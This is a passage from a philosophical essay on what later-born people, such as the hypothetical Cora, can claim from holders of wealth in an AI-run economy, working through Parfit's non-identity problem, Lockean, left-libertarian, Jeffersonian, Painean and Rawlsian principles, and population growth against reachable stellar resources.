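A more difficult objection is that the choice of an allocation rule affects who will be born. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, and Parfit argues that if someone had not been conceived within a month of when they were, they would never have existed. Social and economic policies change whom people marry and when they conceive, so the proportion of people who owe their existence to a policy grows over time. Parfit thinks that after one or two centuries, everyone in the community would owe their existence to it. He asks how many of his readers could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

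Much smaller changes also affect who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not exist otherwise. A rule for dividing the world's wealth would surely have a larger effect.

Parfit's main example is a community that chooses to deplete its resources rather than conserve them. Life is slightly better for two centuries than it would have been with conservation, then much worse for many centuries. The people who live in the bad period have lives worth living and would never have existed if the community had chosen conservation, so the choice is not worse for any of them. Parfit still believes there is a moral reason against depletion, and he calls the need to explain that reason the non-identity problem.

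Suppose Cora is born 150 years after the baseline date under an inheritance-only rule and receives nothing. A reserve would have changed who could afford children, when they had them and with whom, so Cora would not have been born and the 4 units it provided would have gone to somebody else. If her life is worth living, she can't say that the choice of rule left her worse off. The ordinary comparison between the rules works for some children conceived soon after the baseline date, who might have existed under either, but not for their great-grandchildren.

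Herstein (2012) notes that this reasoning seems to leave future people without rights on either of the leading theories. This is a difficulty for anyone who appealed to interests to solve the problem of non-existence. If violating Cora's right means setting back her interests, the people who chose the rule seem not to have violated her right.

Parfit considers whether an appeal to rights could still work. In his example, a 14-year-old girl has a child and, because she is so young, gives him a bad start in life, though his life is worth living. If she had waited, she would have had a different child. A man whose mother had been 14 when he was born once wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. If someone had told him that his mother violated his right to a good start, he could have answered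 that he waived it. Parfit concedes that not everyone would waive this right, so an appeal to rights may provide some objection to depletion when later generations have worse lives than some earlier ones.

Parfit sees no plausible right to an even better life when later people will be better off than those who chose depletion. That doesn't rule out a complaint from Cora that she has far less than her contemporaries, even though an economy run by advanced AI could make her far richer than anyone alive today. The people who chose depletion in Parfit's example were poorer than their successors and are dead by the time those successors live, but Cora might share her world with holders who have a million times what she has.

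Parfit also denies that people have a right to a share of any particular resource. He sees no objection if one generation uses up a resource but invents technology that gives its successors the same range of opportunities. So Cora can't claim a fixed fraction of the metal in the asteroid belt. At most she could claim something like equal opportunities, and a share of the total would matter because of what she could do with it.

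### Answers to the non-identity problem

Parfit himself compares outcomes without asking whether they are worse for anyone in particular. He proposes that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one in which people are worse off is worse, even if the two outcomes contain different people. This principle explains why the girl should have waited.

Parfit supports the approach by comparing two medical programmes when there is money for only one. The first would treat pregnant women for a condition that handicaps the children they are carrying. The second would warn women with another condition, which causes the same handicap, to postpone conception for two months, after which the condition disappears. Each would result in 1,000 healthy births a year in place of 1,000 births with the handicap. Cancelling the first programme would be worse for particular children,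 who could have been cured, whereas cancelling the second would be worse for nobody, because women who postponed conception would have had different children. He judges the programmes equally worthwhile.

His principle is less decisive about shares. In the earlier example, every rule divides the same 100 units, so any gain for the children is a loss for someone else. To prefer the reserve to inheritance-only because of his principle, we must also assume that a unit does more for someone with 2.5 units than for someone with 10, which is plausible. But the principle covers only outcomes with the same number of people, and allocation rules also change how many people are born, for example when re-division rewards large families.

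Parfit said in 1984 that a full solution to the non-identity problem would need a wider principle, which he called Theory X. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), he argued for principles that recognise "existential benefits", so that causing someone to exist with a good life can count as benefiting them. One could then object that a rule benefits people less than another rule would have benefited different people.

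Both versions give the people who write an allocation rule a reason to provide for later people, but neither gives Cora a complaint of her own. Her case against the rule would be that somebody else, born in her place, would have had a better life.

Lukas Meyer and others instead change the definition of harm. On their threshold conception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a person can harm someone by causing her to exist below the level at which she ought to be, whether or not she would otherwise have been better off. If Cora is born into hunger because other people own everything, they may have harmed her even though she would never have existed under a different rule.

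The encyclopedia favours setting the threshold at a sufficient level, such as the means to meet basic needs, and leaves room for weaker claims above it. This would protect later-born people from destitution but do little for their shares, because in a rich enough economy holders could meet everyone's basic needs with a tiny fraction of the total. The same limitation appears in the encyclopedia's example of a thief who takes a new convertible from a mansion. The owner remains far above any plausible threshold, yet the thief has clearly harmed him. One remedy is to count a person as harmed if she either falls below the threshold or is worse off than she would otherwise have been. That covers the owner of the car, who would exist with or without the theft, but it doesn't help Cora if her basic needs are met.

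A threshold could also depend on what other people have. The encyclopedia cites George Sher for the idea that people harm later people by causing them to live at a much lower level than their contemporaries. By that standard, leaving Cora with no share while others own galaxies would harm her, however comfortable she was. On its own, the standard would allow any amount of misery that everyone suffered equally, but one could add a minimum for basic needs. It would still need an argument that latecomers ought to have more than enough to live on, which is a question about fairness rather than existence.

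Another answer is that people can violate a right without making its holder worse off. The encyclopedia attributes this view to Rahul Kumar. In *Climate Change and the Rights of Future Generations*, FitzPatrick (2007) also argues that the rights of future people can bind those alive now despite the non-identity problem. For example, suppose an employer cheats a worker out of a month's pay, and the worker has to move to a cheaper town, where he meets the woman he marries. The employer still owes him the money, even though the worker is glad it happened.

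The employer could have paid the worker, but the girl of 14 could never have given that particular child a mature mother. Parfit takes this seriously as a reason to doubt that she violated the child's right. Cora's right to a share, if she has one, is more like the worker's right to wages, because the assets still exist and somebody could transfer some of them to her tomorrow.

### Complaining to the living

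Cora could complain about what the holders are doing today, instead of about the choice of a rule 150 years before. She now exists, so the argument from non-existence doesn't apply to this complaint. Even the choice theory gives her rights once she is an adult. Steiner and Vallentyne say that overlap between generations makes a very significant difference on that theory, because later people then exist and have rights while earlier people are still acting.

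The non-identity problem no longer applies either. If the holders gave Cora 4 units tomorrow, she would be the same person with 4 more units, so their refusal leaves her worse off than giving would.

That is not possible in Parfit's depletion case, because the people who chose depletion have died and the resources are gone. Under a scheme that preserves shares, the assets still exist, and if people live long enough, the original holders are still alive too.

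This move has a precedent in debates about historical injustice. Sher argues that failing to repair an old wrong can be a new wrong against people born since. In discussing reparations to Black Americans, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a girl named Eulah. After her conception, the government fails to protect her family's civil rights or to compensate for earlier harms, and this affects how she grows up. She might never have existed without those earlier harms, but the government could have acted justly after her conception without changing who she was. Cora's case is easier in one way, because it doesn't require anyone to have acted wrongly on the baseline date. The holders may have been entitled to everything while there was nobody else to share it with.

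Steiner and Vallentyne describe property rights that are conditional from the start. Suppose natural resources are worth 90 units and there are ten people, so each may take 9. When twenty more people arrive, an equal share falls to 3, and anyone holding more has to give up the excess or pay compensation.

Their example assumes that people arrive as adults through the forces of nature, and it covers land, minerals, space and abandoned goods rather than everything people make. They think parents who deliberately have a child must provide the child's share, and that other people have to step in only if the parents can't be made to. In each case the claim is against someone living.

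Ending the rule now wouldn't undo Cora's birth, so a holder can't dismiss her complaint by saying that she wouldn't exist without the rule. The man who wrote to *The Times* had a reason to waive his supposed right to a better start, because only his never being born could have prevented the bad one. Cora would still exist if she got her share, so she has no similar reason to waive her claim to it.

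The holder has a stronger argument if he admits that Cora exists but denies that she has any claim on his property. Some libertarians think people can acquire unowned things just by claiming them, with no duty to leave anything for others. Steiner and Vallentyne reject this view because it would let one person take the entire world and leave everyone else in misery. A more moderate holder could say that he has left Cora enough. They then have the same dispute about property that they would have if both had been alive on the baseline date. Cora's late birth no longer counts against her, though she could still lose the dispute.

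### When the assets are gone

Cora can demand only what living people can still hand over. Suppose the ten original holders start with 100 units and use up 40 before five children are born. If the remaining 60 are divided equally, each of the fifteen people gets 4 units, rather than the 6.67 each would have received from an equal division of the original 100.

The children may still be able to get the full 6.67. Steiner and Vallentyne treat an equal share as an initial share, so someone who has used part of it can't demand a new equal share of what remains. Each of the ten has already had 4 of their 6.67 units, so they can keep 2.67 each and each child can get 6.67, which adds up to the 60 units left. The children's claim is on the present holders, and past consumption counts only as part of what each holder has already received, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise.

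But if the ten had used up 80 units, the children could get only 4 each even if the holders gave up everything. Their remaining complaint would be about what was done before they were born, and many of them may exist only because of it. The same difficulty arises if the people who used up the resources have died. It could easily arise in Forethought's example of parties burning the energy of whole stars to speed up their probes.

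Assets can also still exist when nobody is able to hand them over. Someone who sends out self-directed probes that can't be recalled might still own a distant galaxy on paper, but couldn't give Cora control of it. A trust could put nearby assets out of reach too. Cora can usually make her request to the beneficiaries, or to the courts that enforce the founder's terms. But if an AI enforces those terms by itself and nobody can change them, no living person can grant her request.

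Philosophers disagree about whether the wishes of a trust's founder should count at all against someone born later. Steiner and Vallentyne think the dead have no rights, though founders can get around this by transferring conditional rights while alive. Feinberg thinks people's interests in how others dispose of their property can survive them and give rise to claims against the living. But he also says these interests do not last forever, which suggests that a founder's claim might lapse early in the life of a perpetual trust.

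Holders who expect complaints from later-born people therefore have a motive to consume their assets or lock them away before those people are born. The conditional rights that Feinberg and Elliot describe would forbid some of this, most clearly where the same people would be born either way. For people whose existence depends on what holders do, the threshold conception supports a minimum, and Parfit's impersonal principle gives holders a reason to restrain themselves but gives no one a claim.

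Gheaus offers a way to extend protection further by starting with children already alive. On her account, adults owe these children enough to raise children of their own, who must be able to do the same. The duty is to existing people, but it requires leaving enough for indefinitely many generations. It would rule out burning everything just after the baseline date if any children were alive then. Like the threshold, it secures enough for later people but not an equal share.

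### A share is not a right to be born

Even if later-born people can claim a share, it doesn't follow that possible people can claim to be brought into existence. Other people owe Cora a share only on the condition that she comes to exist. Similarly, a host may owe every guest a meal without owing anyone an invitation.

Steiner and Vallentyne hold that nobody owes it to a possible person to create her, however wonderful her life would be, because rights depend on choices or interests, and someone who is never created never has either. But they also hold that if her parents do create her, their choice to do so doesn't reduce her claim to an equal share. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a digital mind with interests of its own. People might owe it something once it was running, without owing it to any possible mind to start it.

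In the ten-person example, then, if Ann and Ben have no children, the ten can keep all 100 units and nobody's claim goes unmet. If they had set aside a reserve, they could leave it unused forever without wronging anyone.

If only people who will be born can have claims, those who hold the shares can ensure that no later claim goes unmet by preventing further births. They also have a financial motive, since each new claimant would reduce what they can keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that an account based on rights and a sufficient minimum may give no reason to prefer a future full of people with excellent lives to a future with no people. Anyone who objects to ten immortals preventing further births would have to appeal to the value of the lives that could have followed, or to the claims of people who already exist. For example, if nine of the immortals forbade the tenth,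 Ann, to have a child in order to protect their shares, she could complain on her own behalf.

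## What a fair share for later people would be

Suppose the other immortals relent and Ann has her child. On most of the views above, the child now has a claim, but nothing so far settles how much the child is owed. Philosophers' answers range from rescue in an emergency to an exactly equal share. Most of them wrote about farmland and assumed that owners die and that one person can work only so much land. Several of their principles give odd results when those assumptions fail.

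### What an owner has to leave

The best-known defence of an inheritance-only rule goes back to Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke begins with a world that God gave to mankind in common and argues that people come to own parts of it through labour. People own their own work, so whoever gathers the acorns or ploughs the field owns the result, at least where "enough, and as good" remains for others, a condition philosophers call Locke's proviso. He compares taking land in this way to taking a long drink from a river, which injures nobody because the whole river is still there.

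Locke thought the proviso was easy to satisfy because one man can plough only a little land and may keep only what he can use before it spoils. A cultivated acre also yields at least ten times as much as a wild one, so someone who lives off ten acres instead of a hundred has in effect given ninety to everybody else. Locke claimed the world would have enough land for twice its inhabitants if the invention of money had not led people to accept larger holdings.

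Growth from 8 billion people to 16 billion would be the doubling that Locke considered. But he relies on the limits of human labour to keep holdings small, and AI would remove those limits. He counts turf that a servant cuts, and grass that a horse eats, as the master's property. By the same reasoning, someone who owned self-copying machines would own whatever they dug up, and the machines could extend those holdings beyond ten acres, or even beyond one solar system.

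Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, wonders whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars comes to own the plot, the planet or the universe. He also sets out an argument that would give later-born people a veto over every existing title:

1. Z is the first person who finds nothing useful left to take.
2. Y took the last piece, which left Z worse off, so Y broke the proviso.
3. X, who took the piece before that, therefore left Y with nothing he could rightfully take, so X broke it too.
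4. The same goes for W, and so on back to A, who took the first piece.

If this is right, the first person born into a fully owned world proves that nobody ever had a permanent title to anything.

Nozick avoids this problem by weakening the proviso. Z might lose the chance to acquire things, or he might lose the use of things he could once have used freely. On Nozick's reading, only the second loss counts against an owner, and the owner can make up for it with compensation. He then argues that private property makes society so productive that people who own no land are still better off than they would be if nobody owned any. He admits he hasn't specified the baseline for this comparison in detail, but he thinks it is so low that only catastrophes fall below it. For example, the owner of the last water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes, even if the others dried up through no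 fault of his, and the owner of an island can't order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea.

This would do little for Cora, who inherited nothing. If somebody pays her enough to live on, she is better off than she would be in a wilderness, which is all Nozick's proviso requires. He notes that private property protects future people because some owners hold resources back to sell in future markets. That helps a later-born person only if she has something to buy the resources with.

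One of Nozick's examples suggests that later people might be owed slightly more. A man finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. He deprives nobody, because nobody else would have found it. But as time passes, it becomes more likely that others would have found it, and Nozick suggests that this might limit the man's right to bequeath it. A similar limit could apply to the first owner of a distant galaxy, whose title would weaken once others would have reached it anyway.

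Locke had a separate reason for letting children inherit at all. In *Of Monarchy, by Inheritance from Adam*, a chapter of his *First Treatise*, he asks why a dead man's goods don't return to the common stock. He answers that parents must provide for their children, and this gives children a title to part of what their parents own, including comforts as well as necessities where the parents can afford them. The eldest has no special right. If there are no relatives, the goods go back to the community.

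Locke gives children a claim on their parents that doesn't depend on the parents' death, so an immortal parent couldn't put it off for ever. But the claim covers only maintenance and education. Locke says a child can't demand her father's power to rule, because she can live well without it. On his view, a child who received a comfortable income but no influence would have no complaint, and neither would a child whose parents had nothing.

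### Equal shares of what nobody made

Steiner and Vallentyne keep a proviso but make it much more demanding. On their version, a person may use or take an unowned thing only if this doesn't disadvantage anyone left with a lifetime opportunity to use natural resources that is worth less than an equal share. They reason that no human created natural resources, so everyone plausibly has some kind of equal claim to them. Shares have to be equal in total value, so someone who burns more than her share of the oil can make up for it by using less water or by leaving a factory behind.

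The rule covers use as well as ownership, because a person could do great damage without claiming to own anything. The example given is someone who destroys natural resources on a massive scale. The rule would also apply to a party that burned up stars to win a race but never registered a title to them.

*Capitalism, justice and equal starts* (Steiner 1987) derives an equal share of natural resource value from a principle of equal liberty, and suggests that each person could receive it as a single payment on reaching adulthood. *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources* (Steiner 2009) likewise concludes that people are entitled to an unconditional initial grant of capital.

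How much this is worth depends on which resources count. If only natural resources do, the rule allows parents to give their children any amount of wealth that people have made. If things people have made count too, the rule limits, normally through a tax, gifts that put a child ahead of others who have less than an equal start. Steiner and Vallentyne leave the choice open.

On the narrow version, Cora could claim an equal part of the value of an untouched galaxy but no part of the robots that someone sends to mine it. Locke attributed nine-tenths of the value of useful things to labour, or more often ninety-nine hundredths, which would make her part tiny. But if machines make labour cheap, scarce energy and materials should account for most of what things cost. The natural part of value, which is the part to be shared equally, would then grow from a modest fraction of what a farm produces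 to what could be most of the economy.

### Dividing by a number nobody knows

An equal share for everyone who will ever live is the total value *V* divided by the number of people *N*. Steiner and Vallentyne assume for simplicity that *N* is finite and known, though in reality nobody knows it even roughly.

Basing each share on the average of the possible population totals doesn't help much. Suppose 10 billion or a trillion people will eventually live, with equal probability. The average is 505 billion, so each person takes one part in 505 billion. If the total is 10 billion, everyone together uses about 2% of the resources and the rest goes to waste. If it is a trillion, the resources run out and the last 495 billion people get nothing.

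The problem is worse if *N* has no upper limit, because any equal share *s* above zero, however small, adds up to more than the total once there are more than *V*/*s* people. The only equal share that can be guaranteed to everyone is therefore zero. A principle meant to protect later people would then forbid everyone, including them, from using anything, even a single apple.

There are several ways to repair it, and each gives something up.

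One approach is to recalculate everyone's share as new people arrive, as Steiner and Vallentyne do when generations overlap. This doesn't require predicting the future, but holders never know how much they will keep. It also works only for assets that still exist when the newcomers arrive.

Another solution separates using a thing from using it up. A field can feed one generation and then the next, so what matters is how many people are alive at once. Dennis (2014) revises property rights along these lines. Each generation has an equal claim on what nature provides, so an owner gets a degree of exclusive use but no unlimited right to waste, destroy or modify things. This works well for land but less well for a star's energy, which people can use only once. It also depends on people dying, because if nobody does, everyone ever born is alive at once and the original difficulty returns.

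A third repair is to ration by time. If each century uses 1% of whatever is left, the stock never runs out. But the shares shrink, from 1% of the original total in the first century to about 0.37% in the hundredth, and they don't depend on how many people live in each century.

Finally, one can drop the count and require only that each generation treat the next one fairly and leave it to do the same. (Steiner and Vallentyne's rule that parents provide for the children they choose to have also avoids a general count, by making the family responsible.) Of all these options, counting again comes closest to the original idea of equality, provided that people don't destroy the assets first.

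### Rights that end when a life ends

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and enjoy what it produces without owning it outright. Jefferson had no need to count future people, because he gave this right to whoever was alive. When a holder dies, his land goes back to society. Society may well pass it to his children, but they inherit it by law and not, as Locke held, by natural right.

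Jefferson was mainly concerned with public debt. If one generation could spend the next one's income, he argued, the earth would belong to the dead. He used mortality tables to work out how long a generation's decisions should last. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, so he set the limit at 19 years for debts, laws and constitutions. He thought the power to repeal old laws wasn't enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way. A law that expires needs no majority to remove it. Under a Jeffersonian rule, fixed shares would lapse unless their holders won them again, so latecomers wouldn't have to win a repeal.

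James Madison replied to Thomas Jefferson five months later with two strong objections. The first was that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. The dead cleared fields and built things, and people who enjoy those improvements owe something in return. Madison thought they could meet this debt only by carrying out the wishes the dead had attached to the improvements. His second objection was that as the nineteenth year approached, most property rights would be about to vanish, so their value would fall, and people who wanted to keep them would struggle violently with people who wanted to change them.

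The first objection supports the claim of an owner who leaves a fleet of robots, but not of one who leaves a registered title to a galaxy that nobody has reached, which contains no improvements. Madison offers a useful test for mixed cases: the burdens passed on to later people shouldn't be larger than the benefits. The second objection applies to any scheme with a known date on which claims reopen.

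Long lives are a bigger problem for Jefferson's proposal than Madison's objections were. Jefferson's term of 19 years is the time it takes for half the adults to die. If nobody dies, the term never ends, and the same people hold the earth in usufruct forever. One could rescue the idea by ending the term once most of the people alive had no say in the allocation. A century after the baseline date, when the population has doubled to 16 billion, half of those alive were born too late to have taken part. Soon after that they would be a majority, and the old allocation would lapse even though nobody had died.

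Thomas Paine shared Jefferson's view that the earth began as common property, but he accepted Madison's point about improvements. In *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96, he argues that cultivators own the value they add to land but owe the community a ground-rent for the land itself. His principle is that nobody born into civilisation should be worse off than if they had been born before it began. He thought many people in Europe were worse off, because they had lost their natural inheritance and received nothing for it.

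Paine proposed to pay every person £15 at the age of 21, and £10 a year from the age of 50. He worked out the cost for England, which then had about 7.5 million people:

| Paine's annual account for England | Amount |
|---|---|
| National capital, from a budget speech by the prime minister, William Pitt | £1,300,000,000 |
| Part that changes hands by death each year (a thirtieth) | £43,333,333 |
| A tenth of the £30,000,000 that goes to direct heirs | £3,000,000 |
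| A fifth of the £13,333,333 that goes to others | £2,666,666 |
| **Fund** | **£5,666,666** |
| 400,000 people over 50, at £10 each | £4,000,000 |
| 90,000 people reaching 21, at £15 each | £1,350,000 |
| Left over, for younger blind and disabled people | £316,666 |

Paine insisted that the payment was a right and not charity, so rich and poor alike would be entitled to it. With £15 each, he said, a young couple could buy a cow and tools to farm a few acres. That was a real start, but only about a twelfth of an equal share of England's capital, which came to about £173 a head.

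Paine chose a tenth because he thought the natural inheritance was worth about that much, which fits his remark that cultivation had multiplied the value of land by ten. Nearly all the value of an untouched asteroid is natural inheritance, so by Paine's reasoning the charge on it should be far higher than a tenth.

Paine proposed collecting the money at death because the dead person gives up nothing and the heir never had a right to that part. But this method raises less each year if people live longer. If adults held their property for 300 years instead of 30, a tenth as much would change hands each year, and the fund would be £566,667. Even if the old got nothing, each of the 90,000 newcomers would receive just over £6. If nobody died, they would receive nothing. Paine's principle doesn't depend on collecting at death, since he says owners owe the ground-rent for as long as they hold the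 land. A yearly charge of about 0.44% on all capital would have raised as much from the living as his original plan raised from estates.

### Saving, matching and leaving enough

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asks what earlier people should build up as well as what they may keep. As Steiner and Vallentyne describe his just savings principle, people have a duty to invest some of their wealth for generations who will be richer than they are, until society reaches a certain level of prosperity. Rawls imagines people choosing this rule without knowing which generation they belong to. This is useful here because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, power between living and future people is permanently unequal. Someone who might turn out to be Cora would not agree to a rule written entirely by the first arrivals.

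The principle awkwardly requires poorer people to make sacrifices for richer ones. Steiner and Vallentyne reject it because they see no duty to invest so that others can be better off than oneself. The dispute hardly matters in an economy that can settle galaxies, because society would long before have passed the level of prosperity at which Rawls's duty to save more ends.

Another of Rawls's principles, the difference principle, would help Cora more. It allows inequalities among members of the same society only if they benefit the worst-off. If the original holders are still alive, she is their contemporary, and they have to justify their larger shares to her on those terms. The usual justification, that large rewards make people work harder, would be difficult to defend once machines do the work.

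A more modest rule asks each generation to pass on at least as much as it received. This seems fair because nobody earned what was already there when they arrived. Steiner and Vallentyne quote two versions. Michael Otsuka wants each generation, at death, to leave resources at least as valuable as those it acquired. Bruce Ackerman wants each new citizen to have as much as their contemporaries and no less than their predecessors. If the population doubles while total resources stay the same, Otsuka's version allows each person's share to halve, but Ackerman's doesn't.

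Axel Gosseries, whose 2001 article Steiner and Vallentyne discuss, suggests a reading of Locke's proviso that requires earlier people to make up only for harm they cause. Suppose two people live at different times, with no overlap, on a planet that is slowly cooling through no fault of theirs. There are 100 units of oil, and both agree that having all of it would exactly make up for the colder climate the second person will face. Steiner and Vallentyne say the first must leave all 100. On Gosseries's suggested reading, the first may burn 50, because he didn't cause the cold. Something similar will happen on a much larger scale as the universe expands and distant galaxies move out of reach. People born late will have fewer resources available even if nobody before them wastes anything, and the two views differ on whether anyone owes them for it.

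Gosseries also tentatively divides resources between generations rather than individuals. If 10 people live first and 20 live second, each generation may use half, so each of the 10 gets a twentieth of the total and each of the 20 gets a fortieth. Steiner and Vallentyne object that justice holds between individuals, so each of the 30 should get a thirtieth. They seem right, particularly where numbers may grow fast, because dividing by generation makes people poorer for being born into a large one, which they couldn't control.

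Rules about matching can also permit large inequalities between people alive at the same time. Steiner and Vallentyne guess that people born later will on average have opportunities at least as good as people have now, thanks to the knowledge and technology they inherit. If so, a rule that compares Cora only with her predecessors would already be satisfied. It would allow her to have a thousand times what people have today but only a thousandth of what her neighbours have.

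The least demanding rule is to leave everyone enough for a decent life. It is appealing because hunger and illness seem bad in themselves, whereas having less than someone else may not be. Steiner and Vallentyne accept this as a minimum condition, at least if "enough" is set low, but they don't think it is sufficient. Suppose nature is rich enough to give everyone a wonderful life, and one person wrecks most of it while leaving enough for everyone to get by. That person has surely wronged the others. Steiner and Vallentyne also note that Richard Arneson doubts anyone can say how much is enough without being arbitrary.

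### Sixteen billion claimants

Applying these principles to the same resources shows how they differ. Suppose there are 16 billion units that never wear out, and 8 billion people hold 2 units each on the baseline date. A century later, the total is the same, all 8 billion are still alive, and 8 billion more people have been born.

| Principle | What each newcomer can claim | If the first holders die |
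|---|---|---|
| Gift and bequest, with Nozick's proviso | Enough to be no worse off than if nobody owned anything | Heirs get what the holders leave them |
| Locke's proviso, read strictly | 1 unit, as good a share as the others then have | Children can also inherit |
| Equal shares (Steiner) | 1 unit | Estates that nobody has given away join the common pool |
| Usufruct (Jefferson) | No set amount while the first holders live | Everything returns to the living, who decide |
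| Payment from estates (Paine) | Nothing | 0.2 units, once all the first holders have died |
| Just savings (Rawls) | No set amount | No set amount |
| As much per head as the first holders received | 2 units, which the total can't cover | 2 units, if estates go to newcomers alone |
| Enough for a good life | Whatever the threshold is, perhaps 0.01 units | The same |

The last column shows the case where the first holders have died, only the 8 billion newcomers remain, and Paine's fund takes a tenth and spends it all on them. Every unit in this example is a natural resource, so Steiner's rule covers all of them. If half the units were robots, the narrow version of his rule would give each newcomer half a unit.

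Two of the principles that sound most generous to later people, Jefferson's and Paine's, give them nothing definite while the first holders live. The rule of matching what one received also fails. With a fixed total, it could have given everyone the same amount only if the first 8 billion people had expected later people and taken 1 unit each.

Under the equal-share rules, the first holders keep an average of 1 unit out of 2. Under the threshold, they keep 1.99. Owners therefore have a strong reason to prefer the threshold, but whether it is also fair depends on how good a life 0.01 units will give a later person.

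### Whether a generous minimum would do

Paine himself wrote that he didn't care how rich some people were, "provided that none be miserable in consequence of it." Many people think the same about an economy run by AI. One commentator on Trammell and Patel's essay would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. A little present-day evidence supports this view. In a meta-analysis published in *Nature*, economic inequality was not in itself associated with poor well-being or mental health, though the studies didn't include anyone who could use a fortune to live a thousand times longer than their neighbours.

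The opposing case centres on that possibility. The reply to the *AI 2040* epilogue argues that years of life rise almost in proportion to resources. It adds that people in rich countries still die of poverty because they ration medicine or have no home, even though they are well off by medieval standards.

Extra spending can bring less and less within a year and still bring just as much over a lifetime, because people can spread it over more years. Suppose a year in which someone spends *c* units is worth *u*(*c*) to them, and they have *R* units altogether. They can live for *R*/*c* years, worth *R* × *u*(*c*)/*c* in total. The best rate of spending is the one that makes *u*(*c*)/*c* largest, whether they are rich or poor, and at that rate the value of their life rises in direct proportion to *R*.

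This assumes that people die only when they run out of resources. Suppose instead that everyone has a one-in-a-million chance each year of dying in an accident that no money can prevent. A person who can afford a million years would then expect to live about 632,000, and a person who can afford a billion years would expect to live about a million. A thousand times the resources would give only 1.6 times the expected lifespan. Very rich people might be able to pay for greater safety or for copies of themselves, but nobody knows how much that would help. This reasoning also assumes that the trillionth year is worth as much as the fortieth. Many people would doubt that, though they might change their minds if they lived that long.

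Even if the claim about years is true, it doesn't quite establish what its supporters want. The ordinary argument for sharing is that a pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. But if a galaxy provides the same number of years whoever owns it, then moving one from a holder to Cora takes an enormous number of years from him, gives her the same number, and leaves the total unchanged. To argue that he should give it up anyway, she has to appeal to fairness, for instance by saying that neither of them made the galaxy and he merely got there first. For that she needs something like Steiner's principle, which doesn't depend on how many years a galaxy provides.

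A minimum has problems too. If it is a fixed sum, it shrinks relative to average income as the economy grows. A minimum that starts at a tenth of average income will be less than a hundred-thousandth of it after a century of 10% annual growth per head. It will still buy what it always bought, but that may not include whatever people by then need to stay alive. Setting the minimum as a fraction of average income would fix this, but the recipient would then have a share of the total, only a smaller one than other people's.

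A minimum also has to last, and people who live on one have little to bargain with when work no longer pays. Owners can spend part of their fortunes on changing the law, and even the commentator who would gladly let others own galaxies concedes that enough wealth soon becomes power. People with a guaranteed income depend on whoever guarantees it, while an equal share of resources would let them refuse a bad offer. The minimum could include political power as part of what everyone needs for a good life, but a vote protects its holder only if other people don't have a million times as much influence. Setting a minimum that includes this protection therefore requires considering how much the richest hold.

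## Population growth, dilution and who pays for a new claimant

The comparison of 16 billion claimants assumed 8 billion newcomers, but nobody knows how many there will be. If total resources are *V* and there are *N* people, the average amount per person is *V*/*N*. When resources grow at a rate *g* and population at a rate *n*, the amount per person grows at about *g* − *n*. An equal share is 1/*N* of the total, and that fraction shrinks at about the rate *n* however fast resources grow.

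People can therefore lose part of their share and still get richer. Suppose the total grows by 5% a year and the population by 1%. After 50 years there are 1.64 times as many people, so an equal share is 39% smaller, but each person has about seven times as much as before. If the total is fixed, *g* is zero, and the amount each person has falls by the same percentage as their share.

Olsaretti, in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, notes that newcomers can enlarge the total to be shared by cooperating, inventing and producing, so a bigger population can leave everyone with more in absolute terms. This depends on people being useful. Once machines do the inventing and producing, another person adds a claim on the total but does little to increase it.

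Population growth lowers the average share under every rule, but the rule determines whether large families or everyone bears the loss, as the ten-person example showed.

### How long the reachable universe would last

The most that anyone could divide is the matter that spacecraft from Earth could reach. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, roughly estimates this at about 20 billion times the ordinary matter in the Milky Way. An equal split among 8 billion people would give each person about 2.5 times the Milky Way's ordinary matter.

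If the population grew by 1% a year, there would be less than one galaxy per person after about 92 years. After a thousand years there would be about 168 trillion people, 21,000 times as many as now, and about 8,400 of them would share each galaxy. Each person would still have about 12 million stars if a galaxy has 100 billion, which is a low estimate for the Milky Way. After about 2,640 years, each would have one star. Growth of 0.1% a year would only delay this to about 26,000 years from now.

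Long before then, the speed of light would cause a shortage. Most of those galaxies are millions or billions of light years away, and settlers can use only what they have had time to reach. Singularity Weblog's *Limiting Factors* makes the argument for economies growing at 1.3% and 3% a year. Steady growth is exponential, whereas the number of planets within reach rises only with the cube of the distance travelled. The post counts about 15,000 stars within 100 light years. If settlers leave at the speed of light, stars are equally dense everywhere and the population grows by 1% a year from 8 billion, the figures are as follows:

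| Years since departure | Stars within reach | Population | People per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15,000 | 22 billion | 1.4 million |
| 300 | 405,000 | 158 billion | 390,000 |
| 1,000 | 15 million | 168 trillion | 11 million |
| 2,000 | 120 million | 3.5 quintillion | 29 billion |

For the first three centuries, the number of stars per settler rises. After *t* years the settlers have reached a volume proportional to *t*³, which grows at a rate of 3/*t*. That is 3% a year after 100 years, 1% after 300 and 0.3% after 1,000. The population keeps growing at 1% a year, so from about year 300 onward it grows faster than the supply of stars. Slower population growth delays this change (to year 3,000 at a rate of 0.1%) but doesn't prevent it. The later rows of the table also overstate the supply of stars, because the Milky Way is a thin disc and a growing sphere soon extends past its edges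 into emptier space.

People might learn to get more out of each star, but they would have to improve exponentially forever to keep up with a population that grows at a constant rate. So unless births fall or deaths rise, each person's holding will shrink towards nothing.

### Projections of a peak

Births are falling. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that women had 3.3 children on average in 1990 and have 2.3 now. In the medium projection of the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the world's population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly declines. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

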